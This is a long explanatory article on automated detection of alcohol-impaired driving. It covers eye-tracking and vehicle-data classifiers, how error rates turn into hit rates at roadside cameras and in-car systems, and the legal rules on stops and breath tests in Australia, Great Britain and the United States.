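A sober driver's eyes move constantly between the road, the mirrors and the instruments. After drinking, drivers have longer fixations (pauses of the gaze), make fewer and shorter saccades (jumps between fixations), and look more at the road straight ahead. They also drift more within the lane, vary their speed more, and steer and brake more abruptly.

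*Leveraging driver vehicle and environment interaction* (Koch, Maritsch and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that alcohol affects vision at a BAC of 0.005 and vehicle control at much higher levels. Driving style also varies a lot among sober people and between motorways and towns. Both are reasons to point the camera at the driver, which is possible with an in-car system but not with a roadside unit that tracks vehicles.

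Researchers have also tried to detect drinking from faces and voices. *Estimating Blood Alcohol Level Through Facial Features for Driver Impairment* (Keshtkaran, 2024) describes a study at Edith Cowan University in which 60 people drove a simulator in front of an ordinary colour camera. The software classified intoxication, down to a BAC of 0.05, with 75 per cent accuracy. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) examines short recordings of drivers' speech, made before drinking and about 30 minutes after, as a proxy for impairment and "not as a definitive intoxication detector".

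### From a minute of driving to a flag

Deuber, Langer and colleagues (2025) used a typical method in *Moving Beyond the Simulator*. An infrared camera behind the steering wheel took 50 pictures a second, and software used them to track the driver's gaze and head movements. The car's internal data network supplied the steering angle, pedal positions and speed. Every second, the software reduced the latest 60 seconds of data to 580 numbers, called features, such as the average length of a fixation or how much the steering varied.

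The software then expresses each feature as a distance from its average in the training data, measured in standard deviations. A statistical model called logistic regression combines the features into a score between 0 and 1:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each x is a feature and each b is a weight. During training, the computer picks the weights that best separate sober driving from driving after alcohol, and gives unhelpful features a weight of zero.

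In a made-up model with only two features, fixation length has a weight of 0.8 and saccade length has a weight of −0.6. A driver's fixations are 1.5 standard deviations longer than average, and her saccades are 1 standard deviation shorter. If b₀ is −0.3, z is 1.5 and her score is 0.82. The system flags her if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.9, even though her driving is the same.

### What the AUROC leaves out

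Most researchers in this field report the AUROC, the chance that a system scores a random drinking driver above a random sober one. Because the AUROC does not depend on the threshold for flagging a driver, it is useful for comparing systems but does not show how many sober drivers a system will flag.

Two systems with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of drinking drivers. Imagine that System A gives 60 per cent of drinking drivers a higher score than any sober driver, and scores the other 40 per cent no differently from sober drivers. System B gives 60 per cent of sober drivers a lower score than any drinking driver, and scores the other 40 per cent no differently from drinking drivers. Both have an AUROC of 0.80. If the police accept flags on only 1 per cent of sober drivers, System A catches about 60 per cent of drinking drivers and System B catches 2.5 per cent.

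Real systems probably fall between these extremes. If the scores of sober and drinking drivers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.80 implies a sensitivity of about 32 per cent at a false positive rate of 5 per cent. Sensitivity drops to about 13 per cent at a false positive rate of 1 per cent and about 3 per cent at 0.1 per cent.

Accuracy, the share of all classifications that are correct, is even less informative. Readers cannot tell from the 75 per cent accuracy in the Edith Cowan study how many of the errors were sober people classed as drunk.

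### A simulator and a test track

The best evidence comes from two Swiss experiments with nearly the same method. In 2021, Koch and colleagues had 30 people each drive a simulator for 30 minutes sober, then 30 minutes at an average BAC of 0.062, and another 30 minutes after it had fallen to an average of 0.027. Eye and head data alone gave an AUROC of 0.88 for detecting any alcohol and 0.79 for detecting a BAC above 0.05.

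Deuber and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 in a real Volkswagen on a closed track, with an instructor in the passenger seat who had his own pedals. Everyone drove sober first, so the researchers wanted to check that the software was detecting alcohol and not practice or tiredness. To do this, they gave 31 people vodka and orange juice and 12 a placebo that they might have taken for alcohol, while 11 drank nothing. All of them drove three times, on the same timetable.

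The AUROC on the track was 0.84 for any alcohol and 0.80 for a BAC above 0.05. When the researchers added the sober groups to the training data, the AUROC for any alcohol fell to 0.80 and the AUROC for a BAC above 0.05 stayed the same. A little of the first result for any alcohol may therefore have come from something other than alcohol, though the drop is small compared with the variation between drivers.

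Both teams also reported errors at the default threshold of 0.5:

| Experiment and task | AUROC | Flagged when over 0.05 | Flagged at low BAC | Flagged when sober |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, any alcohol (Koch and colleagues) | 0.88 | 81% | 69% | 24% |
| Simulator, above 0.05 (Koch and colleagues) | 0.79 | 64% | 40% | 18% |
| Track, any alcohol (Deuber and colleagues) | 0.84 | 83% | 70% | 28% |
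| Track, above 0.05 (Deuber and colleagues) | 0.80 | 64% | 36% | 16% |

The systems designed to detect a BAC above 0.05 missed about a third of over-limit driving and flagged about a sixth of sober driving. They also flagged more than a third of driving by people who had drunk but were well under the limit. Deuber and colleagues wrote that, given the current false positive rates, the systems would need further refinement before they could be used to stop a car.

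The percentages refer to one-minute windows, not to drivers. A half-hour trip contains more than 1,700 overlapping windows. At a false positive rate of 16 per cent per window, a system that acted on the first positive window would flag far more than 16 per cent of sober drivers.

Combining windows can reduce such errors. When Koch and colleagues based each decision on a vote across 150 windows, the AUROC for a BAC above 0.05 rose from 0.79 to 0.85. Under the bell-curve assumption, that would raise sensitivity at a 1 per cent false positive rate to about 19 per cent, so about four in five over-limit drivers would still go undetected.

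The track system performed best when it used both the camera and the car's own data. For detecting a BAC above 0.05, the AUROC was 0.75 with the camera alone and 0.72 with the car's data alone. Longer windows also improved performance, up to the five-minute maximum tested, but the gains shrank as the windows grew. A roadside unit is at a disadvantage because it can follow a car for only a few seconds and cannot measure pedal use.

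Neither experiment tested the hardest cases, which are drivers just under the limit. In the simulator, nobody drove at a BAC between 0.03 and 0.05, so the software had to separate 0.062 from 0.027 rather than closer levels such as 0.055 and 0.045. On the track, the low-alcohol drives started only once the driver's BAC had dropped below 0.035. Some drivers on real roads will be just under the limit, and the software will make more mistakes with them.

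Performance also varied between drivers. The AUROC on the track had a standard deviation of 0.10, so a driver might easily have had an AUROC of 0.70 or 0.90. For good medical reasons, Deuber and colleagues excluded anyone whose blood or questionnaire answers indicated heavy drinking, and Koch and colleagues did much the same. Neither team therefore tested the system on the practised drinkers who are hardest to deter. Koch and colleagues argue that even experienced drinkers drive worse from a BAC of 0.02. That may be true, but if their driving changes less than other people's, their impairment would still be harder to detect.

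The Bosch lab at two Swiss universities funded both studies, and Bosch supplied the track camera and the software that extracted gaze. The researchers say the funders did not influence the design or analysis.

### Drivers the software has seen before

These results look poor compared with the rest of the field. *How machine learning has been used to detect alcohol-induced driver impairment* (Devcich, Ang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies and found a median accuracy of 89 per cent. Most of the studies used simulators, and the review found methodological problems in many of them.

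A common problem is testing software on people who were also in its training data. Suppose a model is trained on one woman's driving when sober and after four drinks, and she happened to sit lower in the seat on the day she drank. The model can then recognise the drunk session by her posture, and it will score well when tested on other minutes from that session, even though it has learned nothing that would help it detect drinking in a stranger.

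Overlapping windows make the problem worse. If each 60-second window starts one second after the previous one, neighbouring windows share 59 seconds of data. A researcher who randomly splits these windows into training and test sets will therefore test the model on near-copies of its training data.

Both Swiss teams avoided this by training their detectors on all participants but one, testing them on the one left out, and repeating the process for each participant. Deuber and colleagues knew of no earlier study apart from Koch's that had tested a drink-driving detector on drivers it had not been trained on. They also criticised studies that used goggles instead of alcohol to imitate drunkenness.

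Miller, Chestovich and colleagues used an intermediate design in *Detection of Alcohol-Impaired Driving using Eye-Tracking and Vehicle Data via Machine Learning*. They kept all the samples from one drive together, so near-copies of training samples could not appear in the test data. But a person's other drives could still be in the training data, so their results are probably somewhat better than a system would achieve with drivers outside that data. They found that 90-second samples worked better than shorter ones, and that eye data transferred better than vehicle data to simulated roads left out of training, one dark and one gravel.

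### Cameras and police officers

Miller and colleagues probably analysed the experiment reported in *Is in-vehicle technology better than humans at identifying alcohol impairment* (Eichelberger, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which allowed a direct comparison between machines and people. In it, 36 adults drove a simulator sober and at four alcohol levels from 0.10 down to 0.055 while a driver monitoring camera recorded their eyes. Police officers watched videos of the same people and rated them for signs of impairment.

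The camera and the officers both reached an AUROC of 0.75 for detecting an alcohol level of 0.05 or more. At 0.08, the limit in most of the United States, the camera reached 0.63 and the officers 0.64, not much better than guessing. The software probably did worse at 0.08 because it had to tell people at 0.085 from the same people at 0.07. Eichelberger and colleagues concluded that for high accuracy "none of the models tested would be sufficient without additional confirmation".

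These officers had only video, whereas an officer at a car window can also smell alcohol and ask questions. The result suggests that a camera could be about as good at deciding whom to stop as an officer who has only watched the driver, but it does not show that a camera could replace a roadside stop.

The camera was better than the officers at predicting how much drivers weaved within their lane. Its eye measurements explained 36 per cent of the variation, compared with 22 per cent for the officers' ratings. A driver monitoring system may therefore be more useful for preventing crashes than for enforcing a legal limit, since weaving is dangerous whatever causes it.

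Two of the researchers, Jonny Kuo and Michael Lenné, work for Seeing Machines, which supplied the camera. Five months before the study came out, the company unveiled the alcohol feature that MADD cites and said it detects impairment at a BAC of 0.05 or higher (Awan, 2025, *Seeing Machines DMS tech detects alcohol-impaired driving*). The commercial product may use better software than the study did. But a system with an AUROC of 0.75 could also be said to detect impairment, because it does better than chance. A buyer would need to know the sensitivity and false positive rate, at a stated threshold, for drivers who were not in the software's training data.

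Independent reviewers have not found a product that meets such a standard. In *Assessment of Driver Monitoring Systems for Alcohol Impairment Detection*, a report for NHTSA, Prendez, Brown and colleagues (2024) looked at 331 technologies as they stood in October 2022. None was a commercial product that could identify alcohol impairment in someone driving. They also found a lack of clinical evidence that cameras alone can do this, but considered systems that combine several kinds of measurement promising.

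NHTSA has not decided how accurate the mandated American technology must be. In its 2026 report to Congress, it used 99.9 per cent as an example and said it knew of no technology claimed to come anywhere close.

### Limiting false alarms over a whole trip

A system that checks a driver every second has hundreds of chances to be wrong on each trip. The best solution so far comes from rental e-scooters. In *In-Ride Alcohol-Impairment Detection in E-Scooterists with False-Alarm Control*, Capuccini and Pai (2026) designed a detector that limits the share of sober rides that ever set off an alarm. Both researchers work for the rental company Voi.

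Sensors on the scooter record its acceleration, rotation and throttle position. Every second, software measures how irregular each signal has been over the last ten seconds and turns the result into a score. It keeps a running average of the scores, which it pulls towards a typical sober value so that a few odd seconds at the start cannot set off the alarm.

The threshold comes from sober rides. For each one, the researchers recorded the highest value that the running average ever reached. They then ranked these peaks. If there are K sober rides and the highest acceptable false alarm rate is α, the threshold is the peak whose rank, counting from the lowest, is

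(K + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.

With 43 sober rides and an α of 0.023, the alarm sounds only if a rider's score rises above the highest peak from those rides. If a new sober rider is no different from the earlier ones, each of the 44 rides is equally likely to have the highest peak, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 44, or 2.3 per cent. Because the method uses the peak of a whole ride, this limit holds however many times the software checks during the ride.

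Capuccini and Pai tested the detector on 141 rides by 25 people on an indoor track. At the 2.3 per cent limit, it raised a false alarm on 2 per cent of sober rides. At the same setting, a simpler detector that tested each window separately raised one on 11 per cent.

The strict threshold makes the detector miss more rides at low BAC. It caught 91 per cent of rides at a BAC of 0.08, typically within 25 seconds, but only 50 per cent at 0.05. Detection might be better for the people most at risk. Capuccini and Pai cite Swedish data in which the median BAC of fatally injured riders who had been drinking was between 0.12 and 0.20, depending on the type of vehicle. Nobody has tested the detector at those levels, because getting volunteers that drunk would be dangerous.

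The 2 per cent figure comes from one false alarm in 45 sober rides, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7 per cent. Each person rode sober first and drunk later, with no control group like the one on the Swiss track, so some of the difference could be due to practice or tiredness. The scooter was also limited to 7 km/h on a course without traffic.

The mathematical guarantee also requires new sober rides to resemble those used to set the threshold. Capuccini and Pai suggest using rides from weekday mornings, when few people are drunk. But sober riders at 1 a.m. on a Saturday are riding in the dark and often tired, so they may be less steady than weekday commuters. A threshold based on commuters could then flag far more than 2.3 per cent of sober rides late at night, when the operator most needs the detector. To set a threshold for those hours, the operator would need late-night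 rides known to be sober, which would probably mean breath-testing riders.

The detector also compares riders with their own earlier rides. This is practical for a rental company with customer accounts, and might be for a family car, but a roadside camera has no record of a passing driver's earlier trips. Someone who usually rides drunk might appear normal, because the earlier rides used for comparison would be drunk ones too.

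Capuccini and Pai recommend that an alarm lead to a warning or a lower speed, with human review of anything more serious. They do not think it should lead to an accusation or a penalty.

### Fatigue, age and illness

Tiredness causes several of the same changes as alcohol, and the two often occur together late at night. They are also hard to separate in an experiment. In the study that Miller and colleagues analysed, everyone drove at the highest alcohol level first and at lower levels as the alcohol wore off, so the drivers were more alert when they were most drunk and drowsier when they were less drunk. A model trained on such data may learn to detect drowsiness in some drives and alcohol in others. The study also had no drives at low but non-zero BAC, so it could not show how often the software would flag someone after one drink.

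Other researchers are collecting data on several kinds of impairment. Gideon, Tamura and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulator Dataset to Support the Study of Impaired Driving*, recorded 52 people at the Toyota Research Institute driving normally, after drinking alcohol and while mentally distracted. *Detecting Impaired Driving* (2025) uses simulator data on alcohol, cannabis and the two together. It describes automated detection from vehicle data as still difficult, although impaired drivers differ significantly from sober ones in steering, speed and lane position.

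Koch and colleagues propose running drowsiness and distraction detectors alongside the alcohol detector, so that the car can discard minutes when the driver was looking at a phone. This would remove some false positives, but the car would also miss some drunk drivers, because drunk people get sleepy and use phones too.

Lasting medical conditions are a separate problem. Koch and colleagues expect their system to fail for people with strabismus (misaligned eyes) or nystagmus (involuntary eye movements). They also expect trouble with very young drivers, who have not yet learned where to look, and very old ones, who process what they see more slowly. The participants in their simulator study were between 21 and 59, so it provides no evidence on either group. Deuber and colleagues note that eye trackers can work less well for some ethnic groups, and report that they did not record their participants'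 ethnicity.

An average false positive rate doesn't show how errors are spread among drivers. Suppose a system wrongly flags 2 per cent of sober trips, and each driver makes 500 such trips a year. If the errors fall on drivers at random, each would get about ten false flags. The average would be the same if one driver in 50 had a condition that set off the system every time, but that driver would get 500 false flags and the others would get none. The e-scooter guarantee has the same weakness, since it limits the average rate across riders, not the rate for any one of them.

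Personal baselines would help such drivers, because a system could learn that a person's eyes always move in an unusual way, but the car would then have to store something close to a medical record. Deuber and colleagues chose not to personalise their system, partly to protect privacy. Without personalisation, it needs only the last 60 seconds of data and never has to identify the driver.

### The roadside trial in Devon and Cornwall

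Police in Devon and Cornwall tested automated impairment detection on real traffic in December 2024, using the type of roadside camera that already detects phone use there. The system recorded normal vehicle movement for two weeks, then alerted officers to vehicles that moved unusually so they could stop the drivers further along the road. Over two nights of live operation, police charged four drivers.

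The system looked for unusual driving, so it did not need examples of drunk driving, which would be hard to collect on a public road. But a learner, a lost tourist or someone towing a caravan for the first time may also drive unusually. Normal driving also varies with the time of day, so a system trained mostly on daytime traffic might flag people for driving normally on empty roads at night.

The four charges show that the police found some offenders, but not how accurate the system was. Four charges from five stops would mean that at least 80 per cent of the stops were justified, while four from 80 stops could mean that only 5 per cent were. The system's accuracy also depends on the flagged drivers whom officers did not stop, who may have been sober or drunk.

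Measuring sensitivity requires breath tests of unflagged drivers as well as a full count of flags and stops. English police cannot do these tests the way Australian checkpoints do, because they are not allowed to breath-test every driver they stop. Researchers could instead ask drivers to take an anonymous, voluntary test, as roadside surveys in other countries have done, though people who have been drinking may be the most likely to refuse.

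## How error rates become numbers of stopped drivers

Sensitivity is the share of drink-drivers that a system flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other drivers that it flags. A police commander also needs to know what share of the drivers officers stop will be drink-drivers. This depends partly on how many drink-drivers are on the road, and on most roads at most hours there are very few.

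### One night at a camera site

Suppose 10,000 cars pass a roadside camera overnight and 100 of the drivers are over the limit, a base rate of 1 per cent. The system has a sensitivity of 60 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent. It flags 60 of the 100 over-limit drivers and misses the other 40. It also flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 drivers who are not over the limit, or 495 people. Police therefore receive 555 flags, of which 60 are correct, so the hit rate is about 11 per cent. Officers who stopped cars at random would have a hit rate of 1 per cent.

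The false positive rate is 5 per cent, which means the system flags 5 per cent of the under-limit drivers who drive past it. People easily confuse this rate with the share of flagged drivers who are under the limit, which is 89 per cent.

The same calculation as a formula is:

hit rate = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If 1% of drivers are impaired and the system flags 60% of them, it correctly flags 0.60 × 0.01, or 0.006, of all drivers. If it also flags 5% of the unimpaired drivers, that adds 0.05 × 0.99, or 0.0495, for a total of 0.0555. The share of flagged drivers who are impaired is therefore 0.006 / 0.0555, or about 0.108.

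The arithmetic is easier to do mentally with odds. Among passing drivers, 1 is over the limit for every 99 who are not. An over-limit driver is 12 times as likely to be flagged as any other driver (60% versus 5%), so the odds that a flagged driver is over the limit are 12 to 99. A camera with this sensitivity and false positive rate multiplies the odds by 12 wherever police put it, so odds that are tiny to begin with will still be small among flagged drivers.

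These assumptions overstate the accuracy of current technology. Under the bell-curve assumption, a sensitivity of 60 per cent at a 5 per cent false positive rate implies an AUROC of about 0.91. With the 32 per cent sensitivity that the Swiss track result implies, the camera would flag 32 over-limit drivers and the same 495 drivers under the limit, so only 6 per cent of flagged drivers would be over the limit. Many of the 495 would probably have had a drink or two.

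### Other roads and other thresholds

Police in Canberra caught 64 drink-drivers in almost 23,000 tests in December 2025, or about 0.3 per cent, according to ACT Policing's *144 drink and drug drivers caught in December* (2026). Streetsblog USA's *The Ultimate Solution to Impaired Driving Is Within Reach* (2023) reports that 1.5 per cent of drivers were over the limit in the last American roadside survey, in 2013–14. The share was 2 or 3 per cent around the Rajasthan checkpoints. Surveys in Adelaide and Perth found the highest rates after midnight, according to Wundersitz and Woolley's *Best practice review of drink driving enforcement in South Australia* (2008).

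The table gives the hit rate at three base rates. Each row shows the same hypothetical system at a different threshold, and the sensitivities again assume bell curves.

| False positive rate | Sensitivity | Hit rate, base rate 0.3% | Hit rate, base rate 1% | Hit rate, base rate 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85% | 1.3% | 4% | 12% |
| 5% | 60% | 3.5% | 11% | 27% |
| 1% | 33% | 9% | 25% | 51% |
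| 0.1% | 12% | 27% | 55% | 79% |

About half the flags are correct when the false positive rate equals the sensitivity multiplied by the base rate. At a 1 per cent base rate, a system that detects 60 per cent of drinking drivers would need a false positive rate of about 0.6 per cent to reach that point.

A stricter threshold makes a larger share of flags correct but misses more drinking drivers. In the bottom row, at a 1 per cent base rate, most flags are correct but 88 of the 100 over-limit drivers are not flagged. Geoff Collins, the UK general manager of Acusensus, which makes the Devon and Cornwall cameras, told Top Gear that the company would have to find a balance between flagging everyone and stopping one car in 10,000. He did not yet know how many variables that would take.

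The number of false positives for each extra detection rises quickly as the threshold falls. At a base rate of 1 per cent, moving from the bottom row to the one above it finds 21 more over-limit drivers and flags 89 more innocent ones, or about four for each extra detection. Moving up to a 5 per cent false positive rate adds about 15 false positives for each extra detection, and moving from there to 20 per cent adds about 59. The choice of threshold depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false positive.

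Police can catch fewer drink-drivers even when a larger share of tests is positive. In New South Wales, close to 0.5 per cent of random breath tests in 2020 were positive, up from 0.3 per cent in 2019, according to NRMA's *RBT Every Driver*. But police did only 2.8 million tests in 2020, less than half as many as the year before, so they probably caught about 14,000 drink-drivers, compared with about 18,000 in 2019.

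### 227 billion trips

A roadside camera can be used where and when drink-driving is most common, but a system built into every car has to assess drivers on all trips. In its 2026 report to Congress, NHTSA cites an estimate that Americans make 227 billion driving trips a year, and another that they drove while impaired by alcohol about 127 million times in 2020. Dividing the second number by the first gives a base rate of about 0.06 per cent, or one trip in 1,800. This figure is rough because the two estimates cover different years and people may not admit to every drunken trip.

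If NHTSA's example of 99.9 per cent accuracy means that the system correctly classifies 99.9 per cent of drunk trips and 99.9 per cent of sober ones, it would miss about 127,000 of the 127 million drunk trips. It would also flag about 227 million sober trips, or about 620,000 a day, so only about 36 per cent of the trips it flagged would be drunk.

If 99.9 per cent instead means the share of all trips that the system classifies correctly, the standard is almost worthless. A car with no detector would meet it, because treating every driver as sober is correct on 99.94 per cent of trips. Any legal standard would therefore need separate limits for misses and false positives.

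NHTSA wrote that 99.9 per cent accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both false positives and false negatives. That is far below 227 million, and the agency does not show its calculation. It may have drawn on someone else's earlier estimate for a more accurate system. Bradbury (2024), a former acting transport secretary then at the conservative Heritage Foundation, submitted *Comments for the Record* to the agency. He started from the same 227 billion trips, used a false positive rate of one in 10,000, which is 99.99 per cent accuracy, and concluded that the technology would disrupt millions of trips. Those figures give about 23 million false positives, which fits NHTSA's phrase.

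NHTSA may also have been thinking of the early years, when few cars would have the system, though both explanations are guesses. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, there would be about 2 million errors a year if equipped cars made 1 per cent of trips and about 23 million if they made 10 per cent. Once every car had the system, there would be about 227 million, based on the agency's own figures.

In its December 2024 report, NHTSA counted a flag on a driver below the legal limit as a false positive, while the 2026 report mentions only sober drivers. The 2024 definition would produce more false positives because the system would be less accurate for drivers who had drunk a little. If it were equally accurate for everyone, the total would be much the same under either definition, since so few trips involve drunk drivers.

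The base rate of 0.06 per cent is an average over the whole day. The roadside survey that found 1.5 per cent of drivers over the limit covered weekend nights, and at that base rate about 94 per cent of the same system's flags would be correct. The system could use the car's clock to adjust for this difference. NHTSA (2024) suggests that time of day could help confirm other signs of drowsiness or drinking, and notes that most drink-driving deaths occur between 6 p.m. and 3 a.m. A system that set a lower threshold at 1 a.m. than at 9 a.m. would catch more drinking drivers for the same number of errors, but it would shift those errors on to nurses, cleaners and others who drive home from work at night.

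### When the same driver sets off the system again

Police could try to reduce false positives by putting a second, identical camera a mile beyond the first and stopping only the cars that both flag. If the two cameras made their mistakes independently, the second would remove 95 per cent of the false positives. In the first example of 10,000 cars, police would stop 36 over-limit drivers and about 25 others, and the hit rate would rise from 11 to 59 per cent.

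However, the two cameras' mistakes are not independent, because whatever caused the first flag is often still there a mile later. A driver who is tired, or towing a caravan for the first time, will probably weave past both cameras. Suppose the second camera flags half of the under-limit drivers flagged by the first, and 80 per cent of the over-limit ones. Police would then stop 48 over-limit drivers and about 248 others, a hit rate of 16 per cent. The second camera still helps, but much less than it would if the mistakes were independent.

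A longer check works the same way. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), which represents carmakers, told NHTSA that a car may need to see persistent signs of impairment before it intervenes. Waiting would remove flags with brief causes, such as a pothole or a crying child. It would prevent few false flags for a driver whose eyes always move unusually.

Some causes of false positives can last for a whole trip or a lifetime. In its 2024 notice, NHTSA asked the public about sunglasses that block infrared light, masks, hats, and myokymia, an involuntary muscle twitch that might cause false positives in older drivers. It also asked how developers could avoid a disproportionate effect on people with disabilities. In NHTSA's research with the University of Iowa, an algorithm for detecting alcohol worked better when fitted to the individual driver, which suggests that some errors come from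 stable differences between people. NHTSA thought that fitting an algorithm to each driver in the country would be very difficult.

When false positives have lasting causes, they fall repeatedly on the same few drivers. If the 227 million false positives in the national example all fell on 1 per cent of drivers, those drivers would average about 100 each a year. Trying again a minute later would also do little to help a driver whose car wrongly refused to start.

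A breath test does not share this weakness, because cataracts or a bad night's sleep cannot put alcohol on a driver's breath.

The system can also miss the same people repeatedly, so a regular drink-driver will not necessarily set off the camera eventually. A sensitivity of 60 per cent could mean that the system always detects six drinkers in ten and never detects the other four, however often they drive past.

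### How well police choose without a camera

Devon and Cornwall Police carried out 11,417 roadside breath tests between April 2025 and June 2026, and 1,409 of them, about one in eight, were positive, as Totnes Today reported from figures the force released under the Freedom of Information Act. That is slightly better than the imaginary camera's one in nine.

The comparison is biased against the camera, though, because the camera's hit rate is a share of all stops. Officers usually decide whether to breath-test someone after stopping the car, when they can smell the driver's breath, and some tests follow collisions. On the evening of 19 December 2025, officers in South Devon stopped 87 vehicles but breath-tested only 24 of the drivers, according to Devon & Cornwall Police's *Police urge drivers to stay sober or use public transport*. If that ratio were typical, one positive test in eight would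 mean roughly one drink-driver in 30 stops.

None of those 24 tests was positive, but results vary a great deal between operations. On a Friday and Saturday in June 2026, officers in the same area made 19 traffic stops and arrested four people for drink-driving, according to Devon & Cornwall Police's *Twelve people arrested as police target drivers to stop serious injury*. The force's two-night camera trial also caught four drunk drivers, according to Honest John's *‘Phenomenal’ AI camera trial already changing driver behaviour* (2025). The numbers are too small, and the places too different, to say which method is better, but ordinary policing can evidently catch four drivers in two nights.

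Top Gear reported that officers in the trial would also stop suspicious-looking drivers whom the system had not flagged. This would allow a comparison of the system's and the officers' hit rates on the same road and night. It would not reveal how many drinking drivers the system had missed, because a drunk driver whom the system does not flag may also look normal to an officer.

The force's monthly figures do not show clearly whether testing more people lowers the share of positive results. Officers did the most tests in December 2025, when 9 per cent were positive, compared with 15 per cent in May 2025. That fits the idea that a busy campaign reaches drivers who give less cause for suspicion. But June 2026, the month with the fewest tests, had the lowest rate, at 8 per cent, although some of its results may have arrived late.

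Police can also choose where and when to test, rather than which car to stop. A camera could add to this, because the share of drivers over the limit at a well-chosen site becomes the camera's base rate there. If 2.9 per cent of drivers at a site are over the limit, as in South Australia's targeted tests, the imaginary camera's hit rate is about 26 per cent. At 0.57 per cent, the rate in the state's other tests, it is about 6 per cent. The choice of site therefore affects the hit rate about as much as very large improvements in the software would.

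Yu and colleagues used a computer model of Victoria's roads to try to choose better test sites. On average, a random daily schedule of sites produced 13 positive results from 8,402 simulated tests. A schedule optimised with crash and traffic records produced 55 from 9,620, nearly four times as many per test. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the researchers used the same crash records to plan the sites and to generate the simulated drink-drivers. They also did not allow for drivers learning where the sites were, as drivers in Rajasthan did.

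### How many cars a patrol can stop

At the imaginary site, 555 flags in an eight-hour night is one every 52 seconds. As a rough guide to how many drivers officers can test, police at a morning checkpoint in Truro, Cornwall, did 41 breath tests in about two and a half hours, according to Devon & Cornwall Police's *Morning after drink driving operation carried out in Truro*. At that rate, about 16 an hour, they would do about 130 in an eight-hour night.

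The table shows the expected results at each threshold for a patrol that can make 130 stops, assuming that 100 of the 10,000 passing drivers are over the limit and that officers choose at random which flagged cars to stop.

| False positive rate | Cars flagged | Cars stopped | Under-limit drivers stopped | Drink-drivers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,065 | 130 | 125 | 5 |
| 5% | 555 | 130 | 116 | 14 |
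| 1% | 132 | 130 | 98 | 32 |
| 0.1% | 22 | 22 | 10 | 12 |

Stopping 130 cars without a camera would catch one or two drink-drivers. The camera improves on that at every threshold, but the threshold that detects the most drink-drivers leads to the fewest being caught. At a 20 per cent false positive rate, the system detects 85 drink-drivers, but officers are too busy with other cars to stop 80 of them. The patrol catches the most drink-drivers when the threshold produces about as many flags as officers can handle. Up to that point, a stricter threshold both catches more drink-drivers and stops fewer innocent people. Beyond it, police have to trade one goal against the other, because officers would stand idle while drink-drivers passed.

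The best threshold therefore depends on the size of the patrol. With 555 stops available, police could use the 5 per cent setting and catch all 60 impaired drivers it flags. Software could adjust the threshold automatically by ranking the cars that have just passed and directing each free officer to the one with the highest score.

Patrols using the camera would probably make stops more slowly than the Truro pace. Picking a particular car out of moving traffic takes longer than waving in the next one, and none of the Truro drivers failed the breath test. An officer who arrests a drink-driver may have to leave the roadside to take the driver to a police station for an evidential test. A higher hit rate would lead to more arrests, so a patrol with an accurate camera would make fewer stops in a night than one that mostly tested sober people.

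## What the law lets police do with a flag

Suppose a sober man drifts over a lane line late at night because his children are fighting in the back seat. A roadside camera flags his car and alerts an officer waiting further along the road. Countries differ on whether the officer may pull him over and whether he then has to take a breath test.

### One false positive in three countries

In Australia the flag has almost no legal effect. Police there may breath-test any driver they stop, so an officer in Sydney can test drivers whether or not the camera has flagged them. The camera only helps officers choose whom to test, so a court deciding whether a test was lawful has no reason to ask how accurate the camera is. Pressure to improve an inaccurate camera would have to come from police managers, auditors and voters.

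In Great Britain police can stop him but cannot automatically test him. Section 163 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 obliges drivers to stop when a constable in uniform tells them to, and the constable needs no reason. In *Chief Constable of Gwent v Dash* (1986), the High Court accepted that police may stop cars at random to find out whether the drivers have been drinking. Section 6 of the Act restricts the breath test itself. The constable must reasonably suspect that the driver has alcohol or a drug in his body, or that he committed a traffic offence while the car was moving. (Police may also test drivers after an accident.)

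An officer who smells no drink on the father has little reason to suspect alcohol. But if the camera's clip shows him crossing a solid white line, he has probably committed a traffic offence, and the officer can require a test without suspecting alcohol. If the flag was for driving oddly slowly or drifting within the lane, there may be no offence, and the officer would have to decide whether the flag itself is a reason to suspect drinking. English courts accept suspicion based on a police computer entry, as the Court of Appeal did in *Hough v Chief Constable of Staffordshire* (2001). That entry recorded information about a particular car, though, whereas a flag is only a software estimate.

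In the United States, a traffic stop is a seizure under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Outside a checkpoint, police therefore need at least reasonable suspicion to stop a driver, a lower standard than the probable cause they need for an arrest. A lawful stop does not by itself entitle them to a breath test. In *Birchfield v. North Dakota* (2016), the Supreme Court treated the test as a search, which police may carry out without a warrant after a lawful drink-driving arrest. The rules for handheld tests before an arrest vary from state to state, so a sober driver cannot always use one to clear himself quickly.

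### What the Supreme Court has allowed

No American appeals court seems to have ruled on a stop prompted by an impairment camera, so lawyers would have to argue from four older cases.

In *Delaware v. Prouse* (1979), a patrolman had stopped a car to check the driver's licence. He had seen nothing wrong, and said he made the stop because he "saw the car in the area" and had no complaints to answer. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that police may not do this without reasonable suspicion that they can put into words. The justices reasoned that random checks would find very few unlicensed drivers and would subject every motorist to the "unbridled discretion" of the police.

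A flag partly meets both objections. Stopping cars flagged by the imaginary camera finds about 11 times as many offenders per stop as random selection, and the software chooses the car. The Court also left states free to develop spot checks that do not depend on unconstrained discretion, such as roadblocks. Justice Harry Blackmun assumed that these would include stopping every tenth car. A police department could argue that stopping every car above a fixed score is the same kind of rule. But if a patrol has time to stop only 130 of 555 flagged cars, officers again choose which cars to stop unless the software also selects the 130.

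In *Michigan Department of State Police v. Sitz* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Michigan's sobriety checkpoint programme. The state had run one checkpoint for 75 minutes. Officers stopped 126 vehicles for an average of 25 seconds each and arrested two drivers, about 1.6 per cent of those stopped. The Michigan courts thought this ineffective, but the Supreme Court left the choice between reasonable methods to officials.

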